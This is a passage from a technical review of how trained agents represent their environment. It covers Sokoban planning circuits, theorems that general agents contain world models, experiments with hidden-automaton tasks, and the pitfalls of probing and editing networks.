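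$$\Delta R(x, y) = s\,[R(x-1, y) + R(x+1, y)] + t\,[D(x, y-1) + D(x+1, y)]$$

with rows counted from the top. The first term extends a route forwards. If the plan is to push a box right from the square on the left, the box will arrive here and could continue to the right. The second term extends a route backwards. If the plan already includes a push to the right from the next square, a push to the right from here would bring a box there. The terms with weight $t$ do the same around corners. In the trained network the straight weights are larger than the turning weights, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

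This pattern appears clearly when the researchers average over many kernels, but most individual kernels don't show it in its ideal form. Many have a shifted pattern or an extra square or two.

Other kernels start the process by activating path channels next to boxes and targets. Negative activations at walls and other obstacles then stop routes. The same extension kernels carry these negative values back along a route, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this at moments in 512 levels when part of a plan had suddenly faded beside a square with a negative activation. When they made the negative value positive, the neighbouring part of the plan survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. In one large level, this change made the planned route run through a wall.

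The kernels also explain why the agent fails on large boards. The network can process a board of any size if a small probe replaces its final action layers. On large boards, the plan's activations weaken as a route gets longer, and the agent solved levels with long zigzag corridors only up to 15 × 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2 raised this limit to 25 × 25. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic. The researchers used this account to find a repair that required no retraining, which is fairly strong evidence for it.

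### One plan on a small board

Suppose a box is at the top left of an open 3 × 3 area, at (column, row) = (1,1), and a target is at the bottom right, at (3,3). The table follows the simplified rule and leaves out the weaker activations from turning kernels.

| Stage | Active in "down" | Active in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the box and target | (1,1), (3,2) | (1,1), (2,3) |
| Extend by one square | adds (1,2), (3,1) | adds (2,1), (1,3) |
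| Choose at the box | keeps (1,1), (1,2) | keeps (1,3), (2,3) |

At the start, a push from (3,2) or (2,3) would put a box on the target, so those squares become active along with the box's square. A single extension then completes two routes, one going down twice and then right twice, and the other going right twice and then down twice. They conflict only at (1,1), where the agent can't push the box both down and right.

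The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the stronger one suppresses the other. On a similar board, Taufeeque and colleagues saw both routes in the hidden state during the first step. By the end of the second step, the "down" channel dominated at the box, partly because slightly stronger weights reinforce it, and the other route then faded. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the choice between routes depends on these kernels.

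To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so a kernel copies the "down" plan into an agent channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which connect that square to the agent's current position. Four other channels pick out the planned move at the agent's position, and another four spread it across the whole board for the final layers to use. Editing either group of four changed the action at least 98.9% of the time.

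The agent usually prefers short routes because they tend to connect first, not because anything in this process counts their length. To check this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its hidden state, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each route was missing two squares, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one.

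Researchers disagree on whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a search that runs forwards from boxes and backwards from targets in parallel. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They tentatively concluded that the DRC doesn't do this, because they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. The 2025 paper argues that the strength of a route's activations acts as a value, and therefore calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning.

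The two-route example includes several plans and a selection between them. It is less clear that the agent evaluates the plans, because a route's strength depends on how soon it connects, how straight it is and whether it meets an obstacle, and only indirectly on the reward it would bring. If that counts as evaluation, the process can be called search. The evidence that the agent stores a plan and acts on it is the same either way.

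### Future states or future moves?

An arrow that shows a box's next push describes both the agent's action and a change in the environment. In Sokoban the two always occur together, because boxes move only when the agent pushes them. A probe's accuracy therefore can't show which one the network represents.

Some evidence suggests that the network represents the future of the environment, not just the agent's own actions. Future box pushes are easier to decode than the agent's steps, and editing their representations has more effect on difficult levels. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, so that no action was possible. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the routes later disappeared.

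But the hidden state appears to contain a map of intended pushes rather than complete future boards. The arrows don't show when each push will happen, apart from the rough division into short-term and long-term channels. Someone could use the map to calculate where every box will be in 12 steps only if they also knew the rules and the order in which the agent will move the boxes. A decoder for whole boards, like the one that failed on the chess network, might therefore recover little here, even though the plan is easy to decode square by square.

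A modified game could distinguish the two interpretations. Some of its squares would be conveyor belts that move boxes without a push from the agent. In a network trained on this game, the channels should be active on the belts if they represent future box movements in general, and inactive there if they represent only the agent's own pushes.

### Do the kernels amount to a world model?

The extension kernels encode some of Sokoban's rules, such as that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Together with the negative activations, they also encode that a box can't go through a wall. The 2025 paper describes this as part of a learned transition model. Bush and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent has an "implicit" model of its environment.

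The rules for building a plan are in the network's weights, which are the same for every level, while the hidden state holds the routes that the weights produce. So a probe on the hidden state finds the plan but not the rules that built it. Taufeeque and colleagues could find those rules only by examining the kernels.

The model, as the researchers have described it, is also incomplete. To push a box, the agent must be able to reach the square behind it, but the extension rule doesn't include this requirement. The network must handle this somehow, because some of the plans that Bush and colleagues drew at first required the agent to stand where it couldn't go, and the network then revised them. The kernels also extend routes between boxes and targets, whereas Dreamer's built-in world model can predict the result of any sequence of actions. The DRC therefore has a partial model of transitions,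 specialised for finding routes, and there is no evidence that it can simulate the game in general.

### Unlabelled channels and other networks

Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and some of the labels they did assign fit only loosely. They tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.51 for agent-movement channels. For the 29 channels that combine directions it was 0.48, not much higher than the 0.40 for channels without a label. They consider these figures lower bounds, because a linear prediction misses routes that the network represents and then discards.

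They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle leads to a different plan for no apparent reason.

The main findings hold for other training runs. In four more DRCs with different random seeds, an automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels that predicted future movements or the next action. All four networks had extension kernels, and in most of them competing directions inhibited each other. The automatic method is imperfect. In the original network, it had an F1 score of 73.7% for finding the box and agent channels that the researchers had labelled by hand.

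Bush and colleagues also tested a DRC with nine layers and one pass per move, which is closer to an ordinary recurrent agent. It solved 94.2% of new levels. Its box plans were clearly decodable in layers six to eight, and edits could redirect the agent, although the vectors had to be four times as strong. The team also found plans in a residual network (ResNet), which has no memory of earlier boards. Its plan developed from layer to layer within a single step. This kind of planning therefore does not require a recurrent hidden state, but having one allows the network to keep a plan and improve it over several moves. In the 2024 study, the plans in a different ResNet were nearly as decodable as the DRC's (84.5%) but did not improve from step to step.

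All these networks are convolutional and keep the layout of the board. In an LSTM with a single vector, no group of numbers belongs to a particular square, so researchers couldn't use single-square probes or edit one square at a time. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in one other game, Mini PacMan, but it is also played on a grid where most events depend on neighbouring squares. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an environment without such a layout.

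## When does training produce a representation of the environment state?

Agents trained for reward sometimes store a plan, a rough layout or something close to a belief. In ForageWorld, however, the agent's position was decodable only when an auxiliary loss trained the network to predict it. Theorists have tried to prove that certain kinds of competence require an internal model. Experimenters have varied the task, the training method and the network to see when a representation appears.

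### What a general agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their theorem applies to agents that receive a goal as input and can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also observe the true state at every step and choose its actions deterministically.

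A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

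$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most 0.07 for a transition with probability 0.3, a depth of 101 and a failure rate $\delta$ of 0.1. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent can be ignorant of rare events.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability 0.3. The agent has to try this action ten times, and its first move commits it to reaching $s'$ either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The probability of reaching $s'$ at most twice is 0.38, and the probability of reaching it at most three times is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 2 and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 3. The value of $r$ at which it switches is the median number of successes,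 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.3 for the transition probability. An imperfect agent can choose the less likely goal only if the two goals have similar probabilities. With $\delta = 0.2$ the switch must still happen at 3, but with $\delta = 0.4$ it could happen at 2.

The goals need to extend over several steps. If every goal has to be achieved by the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices don't determine even a rough estimate of the probabilities.

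They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem is about choices and doesn't specify where or in what format the network stores the model. Each choice reveals only one comparison, so estimating a single transition takes many goals. The weights and activations together must produce the right choices, but no single hidden state has to contain the transition probabilities. The rules of Sokoban, for example, were in the convolution kernels rather than the hidden state. A probe could therefore find nothing in an agent that meets every assumption of the theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that a probe may also detect knowledge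 that an agent's choices don't reveal because the agent plans badly.

The goals in the proof are also close to questions about transition probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent must know those probabilities to do well. Agents trained on one reward, like those in the T-maze and Sokoban, may never face such goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't observe the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that always flips a coin between the two goals achieves at least half the best success rate. If the agent makes $m$ trials, which takes a depth of $2m + 1$, the error is at most

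$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the earlier example with a depth of 101, this bound is 0.11 instead of 0.07.

Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough when the agent's choices are deterministic. The agent can be asked to choose between one success and several failures in a row. If the probability of success is 0.3, three failures in a row (0.34) are more likely than one success, but four (0.24) are less likely. From a perfect agent's choices in these two cases, we can infer that the probability of success is between 0.28 and 0.32.

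The same error bound holds under partial observability, even if every state looks identical. The proof doesn't require the agent to work out where it is. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all its trials, and only its first move requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without detecting that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

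*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals about observations. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will produce a certain observation. The theorem assumes a limit on the agent's average regret, the share of the best possible success rate that it loses. Low regret doesn't generally reveal the hidden transitions in this setting. But if two histories end in the same observation and call for opposite, confident bets, the agent's memory must distinguish them.

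In the maze with two noisy cues, for example, the belief in "up" is 0.94 after two "up" cues and 0.06 after two "down" cues. An agent whose memory state is the same after both histories must bet the same way after each. If the two histories are equally common, it wins half its bets instead of 94%, a regret of 0.47. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something about the cues.

One "up" cue and two "up" cues call for the same bet, so the agent can treat them alike, even though the event's probability is 0.80 after one cue and 0.94 after two. To force the agent to distinguish these probabilities, Nayebi offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If that chance is 90%, the agent should choose the lottery after one cue and the bet after two. One can recover the probabilities themselves by using many different lotteries. So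 how precise an agent's memory must be depends on the decisions it faces.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must choose its actions deterministically. Conant and Ashby count the resulting map from states to actions as a model, but the map could assign the same action to every state. On this reading, the theorem does not prove the claim it is often quoted for, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

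Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the original theorem covers only good regulators that aren't needlessly complex. They prove instead that if an agent keeps itself and its environment within a desired set of states, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that update consistently with its sensor readings. But these beliefs may be trivial. For example, a thermostat in a room that never gets cold could do nothing and still meet the new theorem's condition. The observer also chooses the interpretation, so good control alone doesn't mean that a probe will find a representation of the environment.

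These theorems all apply to agents that already perform well. We need experiments to find out whether training produces such agents, and what agents represent when it doesn't.

### Hidden automata

Allchin's hidden automata let researchers measure reward and knowledge of the state separately. During training, an episode lasts 4 to 32 symbols. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. Besides the symbols, the agent sees whether it controls the current step and how many steps remain. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

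Because the automaton is known, the best achievable success rate can be calculated exactly. With $r$ steps left in state $q$, it is

$$V(q, r) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_a V(q_a, r-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \text{mean}_a\, V(q_a, r-1)$$

where $q_a$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and $V(q, 0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this value at the start of the episode, so a scaled reward of 1 is optimal.

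In the parity task, the agent wins if the final number of 1s is even. With one step left, an agent that controls the step can always win, and otherwise it wins half the time. The best success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With two steps left, every symbol leads to a position with this same success rate, so the best rate remains 0.75, as it does for any length. Random play wins half the time, for a scaled reward of 0.67.

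The agent can do better than random play only by making the right choice when it controls the last step. Suppose the first five symbols are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the agent chooses the sixth. There have been three 1s, so it must choose another 1 to make the count even. If it remembers the last four symbols but has forgotten the first, which the environment picked at random, it can only guess. Remembering most of the sequence then earns no more reward than remembering none of it, so training has little partial progress to reinforce. In another two-state task, the agent wins if the last symbol is 0, so it just has to choose 0 and needs no memory.

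Early choices in the parity task also get almost no credit. If a later symbol is random and the agent hasn't yet learned to react to it, the final count is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the agent did before. So an early choice affects the reward only if the agent controls every later step. With ten steps left, the probability of this is about 0.001. Allchin offers this as a possible explanation for the difficulty, not as proof that learning is impossible.

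### Failures of optimisation

A GRU trained directly on the correct states learned to track them perfectly, even in sequences four times longer than those it was trained on. So if a GRU trained for reward doesn't represent the state, its size or design can't be the reason.

Allchin compared two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), the simpler method, makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch of experience several times and limits how much the agent's behaviour changes in each update. The table shows results for parity and for a task in which the agent wins if the binary number it has seen is divisible by three. The probe figures are accuracy above the majority baseline.

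| Training | Parity: scaled reward | Parity: probe | Divisible by 3: scaled reward | Divisible by 3: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, five times as long | 0.67 | +0.02 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| Extra loss that predicts the true state | – | +0.28 | – | +0.36 |

A2C failed on divisibility by three only because it had too little training. On parity, giving A2C five times as much training made no difference, while PPO recovered part of the state. PPO did worse on larger divisors. Its probe score was 99% of that of a network trained with the extra loss for divisor 3, 52% for 5 and 31% for 11.

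Parity is one of the tasks in which no symbol merges two states. A 1 swaps odd and even and a 0 leaves them alone, so the effect of earlier symbols is never lost. In the last-symbol task, a 0 leads to the same state whatever came before, so older symbols stop mattering. Allchin used PPO to train agents on the 153 randomly generated automata. An automaton counts as "state not recovered" if probes achieved less than half of the possible improvement over the majority baseline.

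| Automata | State not recovered | State recovered, scaled reward below 0.85 | State recovered, higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symbol merges states (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Some symbol merges states (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

This property can be checked before training, so it is a useful warning sign. But it doesn't predict the 20 failures in the second row, and Allchin found no structural property that explains them. The sample also includes, by design, many hard automata that would be rare in a random sample.

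Automata reconstructed from real procedures followed the same pattern. The automaton for a barcode checksum has no symbols that merge states, and the agent failed to learn its state. The automata approximated from seven logs of processes such as loan applications and hospital billing all had symbols that merge states, and agents learned all seven.

### When reward and state come apart

An agent could earn high reward through a shortcut without representing the state, but this was rare. The probes didn't recover the state for 106 automata, and agents reached a scaled reward of 0.85 or more on only two of these. On most of the 106, the agent also failed at the task, and the median scaled reward was 0.48.

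The opposite case, where the state was decodable but the reward was low, was more common and occurred in 21 automata. Similarly, in a task where the sequence has to end in 1000, the probe scored 62 points above the majority baseline, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best reward. The barcode agent also earned little, but its probe scored only 3 points above the baseline. Low reward alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent has failed to track the state or failed to use it.

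Allchin tested whether agents used a decodable state in a similar task, where the sequence has to end in 101. Editing the hidden state along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Three of the five runs were above the random level, so agents trained in the same way differed in whether the edit affected their actions.

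A model's reward can also collapse during training while the environment state remains decodable from its activations. Allchin trained a Qwen2.5 language model, which isn't a recurrent agent, to steer a sequence towards numbers divisible by seven. Its activations already held much of the state before this training. In one run, its reward later collapsed to below that of random play, but a linear probe still decoded the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, where chance was at most 0.20.

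### Prediction losses and informative observations

A common remedy for weak reward signals is to also train the network to predict its observations. For parity and divisibility by three, predicting the current symbol didn't help and sometimes lowered reward. The environment's symbols are random, so knowing the state doesn't make them easier to predict.

Allchin then added a second symbol to each step of the divisible-by-five task. This symbol identified the current state with probability $\beta$ and was noise otherwise. The extra loss trained the network to predict this symbol before seeing it.

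| Observations and training | Scaled reward | Probe above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Second symbol always noise, with prediction loss | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| Informative on 10% of steps, no prediction loss | 0.90 | +0.38 |
| Informative on 10% of steps, with prediction loss | 0.93 | +0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the observations themselves. The prediction loss mattered more in episodes longer than those used in training, where it raised the scaled reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

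The agent isn't told which symbols are informative. If there is one symbol for each of the five states, the correct one appears on 28% of steps and each of the others on 18%. A single symbol is therefore weak evidence, and the agent benefits from it only by combining it with what it remembers.

Allchin also added an action that left the state unchanged, which raised the scaled reward from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe score from +0.17 to +0.27. With this action, an agent that reaches an accepting state early can then try to stay there, so it is more likely to be in one when the reward arrives.

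### Learning to predict missing observations

Withholding observations can have the opposite effect and make an agent learn to predict without being trained on a prediction loss. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019), an agent had two networks. One chose actions, and the other used the previous observation and action to produce a substitute for the next observation. At each step, the first network received the real observation with probability $p$ and the substitute otherwise, with no signal indicating which it was. Training adjusted both networks only to increase reward.

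In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart and then balance it. It could do this with only 10% of the real observations, and about half the time with 5%. Freeman and colleagues then trained new agents entirely on the substitute observations and moved them to the real task. Some could swing up the pole and balance it briefly. When real observations were plentiful, the second network didn't learn to predict, because the agent didn't need its predictions.

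The predictions were accurate only where the task required accuracy. Swinging the pole up requires a fairly accurate idea of how it moves, but balancing it requires only occasional observations. In one learned model, the pole came to rest at a slight angle instead of upright. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model correctly predicted how the view shifts when the agent moves down or right, which was enough to reach the apples, but not when it moves up or left.

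The design also made predictions easy to recognise, because the second network's output replaced an observation. But in the grid world, a fully connected version of that network produced outputs that nobody could interpret. Agents using it still did almost as well as agents with a convolutional version, so they may have used it as an ordinary hidden state with its own format.

### How the network receives its actions

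Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a small change to the recurrent update can also affect whether a network learns the state. The usual method simply adds the previous action as another input:

$$s_t = \sigma(W x_t + U a_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ contains the new observation and the old hidden state, and $\sigma$ is a squashing function. The multiplicative alternative has a separate weight matrix for each action:

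$$s_t = \sigma(W_{a_{t-1}} x_t)$$

One test used a ring of ten positions, one of which looks different from the rest. The network had to predict when the agent, moving randomly in both directions, would see that position. A clockwise step takes the agent from position 3 to 4, or from 7 to 8. If each unit stands for one position, the multiplicative network can store this shift as a single matrix, and the counterclockwise shift as another. In the additive network, the action contributes the same amount whatever the position, so the update is harder to learn.

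The multiplicative networks made better predictions, although Schlegel and colleagues gave them smaller hidden states to keep the number of weights similar. In t-SNE plots, the multiplicative networks' hidden states clustered by position. For a typical additive network, the plot separated hidden states by previous action but not by position.

No move on the ring merges two positions, so by Allchin's criterion the task should be hard. But the agent can tell where it is each time it reaches the distinctive position, and the network was trained on 20 predictions at every step instead of one reward at the end. These differences probably explain why the network could learn the positions.

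In the ordinary T-maze, the way the network received its actions hardly mattered, and a GRU with no action input did best. The cue in this maze means the same thing however the agent moves afterwards. In a modified version, the agent has to turn, and what it sees depends on which way it faces. Here the multiplicative networks did best, while the additive networks and those without action inputs failed to learn within 300,000 steps.

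### Which conditions favour a representation?

These results suggest that five conditions make a representation of the environment state more likely, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

**Relevance to reward** is the condition with the broadest support. Nayebi's theorem only requires the agent to represent distinctions that affect its bets, and the grid-world models predicted only the movements the agent needed. The GRU agents that Lambrechts and colleagues studied gradually lost information about variables that had no effect on reward. But relevance isn't enough, since A2C didn't learn the state in the parity task, where only the state matters.

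**Adequate optimisation** has the clearest experimental support. Allchin changed the training method while keeping the task and network the same, and the supervised GRU showed that the network could represent the state. But all these tasks are small, and it is unclear how much the training method matters in richer environments. The design of the update also matters for optimisation, since the additive networks failed where multiplicative ones of similar size learned.

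**A need for memory** seems to lead agents to represent the environment state. A proof supports this for agents that do well on bets about future observations. The experiments with withheld observations also support it, since the second network learned to predict only when the agent had to rely on its predictions. The Sokoban agent is a partial exception because it stores a plan although it sees the whole board.

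Some evidence suggests that **the absence of an easier strategy** helps produce a representation of the state. This would explain why the blind navigation agents showed signs of a map while those with a depth sensor showed little. But a sensor also changes other things, including what the agent experiences during training. There is also a risk of deciding which strategy was easier only after seeing which one the agent learned. A better test would measure in advance how quickly a network can learn each strategy separately, then predict which one an agent will adopt. Allchin's results also suggest that shortcuts are not the usual explanation for a missing state representation, since nearly all the agents without one also earned low reward.

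**Informative observations** had a large effect, but the evidence for them is the narrowest because it comes from one task with three to five training runs per condition. They aren't always necessary, since PPO learned most of the state for divisibility by three from the final reward alone. ForageWorld's auxiliary loss is only loosely comparable because it supplied the true position, while Allchin's agents had to infer the state from unreliable hints.

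## What can a decoding result not show?

Even with good baselines, a high probe score doesn't show that the agent uses the decoded information, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing.

### Removing information to see whether it matters

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a systematic way to erase the information that a probe finds, and tried it on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They first train a linear probe for a property. If the probe has a single weight vector $w$, they then remove the part of each activation vector that lies along it:

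$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They train a new probe on the result, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than the majority baseline. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
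|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily decode where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it. They conclude that parts of speech and grammatical relations do matter. The evidence is good for parts of speech but weak for grammatical relations, because removing those meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 would destroy almost everything.

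The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find. If a maze agent stores the treasure's side as the product of two units, like the required turn in the rune example, the procedure removes nothing, and later layers can still compute the side. A recurrent agent may also restore the information at the next step from a copy elsewhere in its hidden state. Researchers therefore have to repeat the removal at every step and check that a new, nonlinear probe cannot find the information afterwards.

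Researchers also need to measure the agent's behaviour, not just the probe's output, to show that the agent uses a decoded direction. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, trained small versions of DreamerV3 and found a direction in the recurrent state that tracks whether the model has recently predicted badly. Removing it changed the probe's score by −0.586, far more than removing any of 50 random directions. Aadithiyan concludes that the model uses this direction, but the probe computes its score from the same direction, so the score would have changed even if the model ignored it.

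The other measurements don't show that the network acts on this information either. The model's error in predicting the next step did not clearly change in any of five training runs. Decisions about when to request a real observation changed in three of the five, but an external rule made those decisions by applying a threshold to the probe's score. The experiment therefore shows only that the information is present and persists over time.

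### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can also produce exactly the predicted behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output, because the output doesn't depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the hidden state's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value for an input of 5. The hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although $h_3$ hasn't changed. The size of the edit comes from the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs, which has no effect on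 the output, but the edit changes the output by making $h_2$ nonzero.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on sentences where it must identify which of two people receives something. They edited one direction in an intermediate layer to change the apparent order of the two names. This reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing all of that layer's activations slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in GPT-2's main stream of activations, the same test only lowered the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5% (a reduction above 100% reverses the average preference).

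Makelov and colleagues call the first case an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term and consider such cases ordinary facts about representations spread over many units. They also point out that the edit to the intermediate layer changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components may share the signal.

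Wu and colleagues' best argument is that $h_3$, the direction everyone accepts, fails the same test. By their calculation, dropping the part of it that can't affect the output lowers the edited output from 5 to 1.8. That figure assumes the remaining direction keeps its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' implementation, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. So the test can't separate the two directions in this small network under either convention, and Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't a general criterion.

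Comparing the edit with replacing the whole layer is more useful. If editing one direction has a large effect but replacing the whole layer has none, the edit is probably not reproducing what the network normally does. Researchers could make the same comparison in a recurrent agent by swapping whole hidden states between two episodes that differ only in the cue. The comparison would still miss some cases, including the small network, where replacing the whole hidden state also gives 5.

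The edited state may also be one that the network never normally enters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle, although both values came from natural states. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of editing the states of language models also produced states that differed from the natural ones.

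These departures are often harmless, because they may have no effect on later layers. But in another of Grant and colleagues' examples, an edit flips a network's decision only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural state. An edit that seems harmless in one context can also change the output in another. This matters especially for recurrent agents, because an abnormal hidden state becomes part of the input to the next step.

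Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training edits to stay close to natural states that have the intended values. In a synthetic test, the distance between the edited and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still worked more than 99% of the time. They warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out abnormal pathways. For agents, it helps to check what happens after the edit, because an agent that takes a new route in Sokoban and solves the level is better evidence than one that changes a single action.

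### When a probe finds nothing

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. For each position, they searched for a separate set of directions such that swapping two hidden states' components along those directions would swap the symbols at that position. This worked every time in networks with 1,024 units but never in those with 48 or 64, even though the smaller networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

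The small networks use the same directions for every position and distinguish the positions by scale. This is like storing the digits 4, 3 and 7 as the number 4.37, which contains all three digits even though no linear function of it gives the middle one. Csordás and colleagues suspected this format because the GRU's gates closed gradually as the sequence went on. They tested it by subtracting one symbol's vector and adding another's, at the scale for the chosen position. This produced the intended sequence 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64.

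Deriving the format from the network's mechanism and then testing it with an edit takes much more work than training a more flexible probe, but it settles whether the probe did the computation.

A probe can also fail because it is applied at the wrong time step. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), probes on a GRU world model of vehicle trajectories decoded the initial y-coordinate with an $R^2$ of 0.98 at step 10, 0.57 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 99. Anyone who probed only the last hidden state could wrongly conclude that the network had never represented this coordinate. Some variables may be decodable only from the change between two hidden states.

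The labels can also separate states that the network does not distinguish. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on about 500 artificial languages. Each network had to decide whether a string belonged to its language, which a finite automaton can do by moving between at most 14 states. Decoders often failed to identify the automaton's exact state, and nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones.

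Michalenko and colleagues then merged the labels in stages, each time combining the two groups of states whose merger raised decoding accuracy most. Accuracy always rises when there are fewer classes, so they compared the results with those from merging states at random. A linear decoder usually became accurate after only a few mergers. In a language of simplified email addresses, for example, the first mergers joined states in which the automaton was reading a run of the letters a to d at different places in the address.

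This suggests that the networks had learned to treat "reading a run of letters" as a single situation. But that can't be the whole explanation for a network that recognises the language perfectly. The study used the smallest automaton for each language, so for any two states, some later string is accepted from one but not the other. A network that had merged the two states would get such a string wrong. So either the networks made some errors, or they kept the distinction in a form that none of the decoders found. Researchers could check by testing the networks on those strings.

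### When two variables share a label

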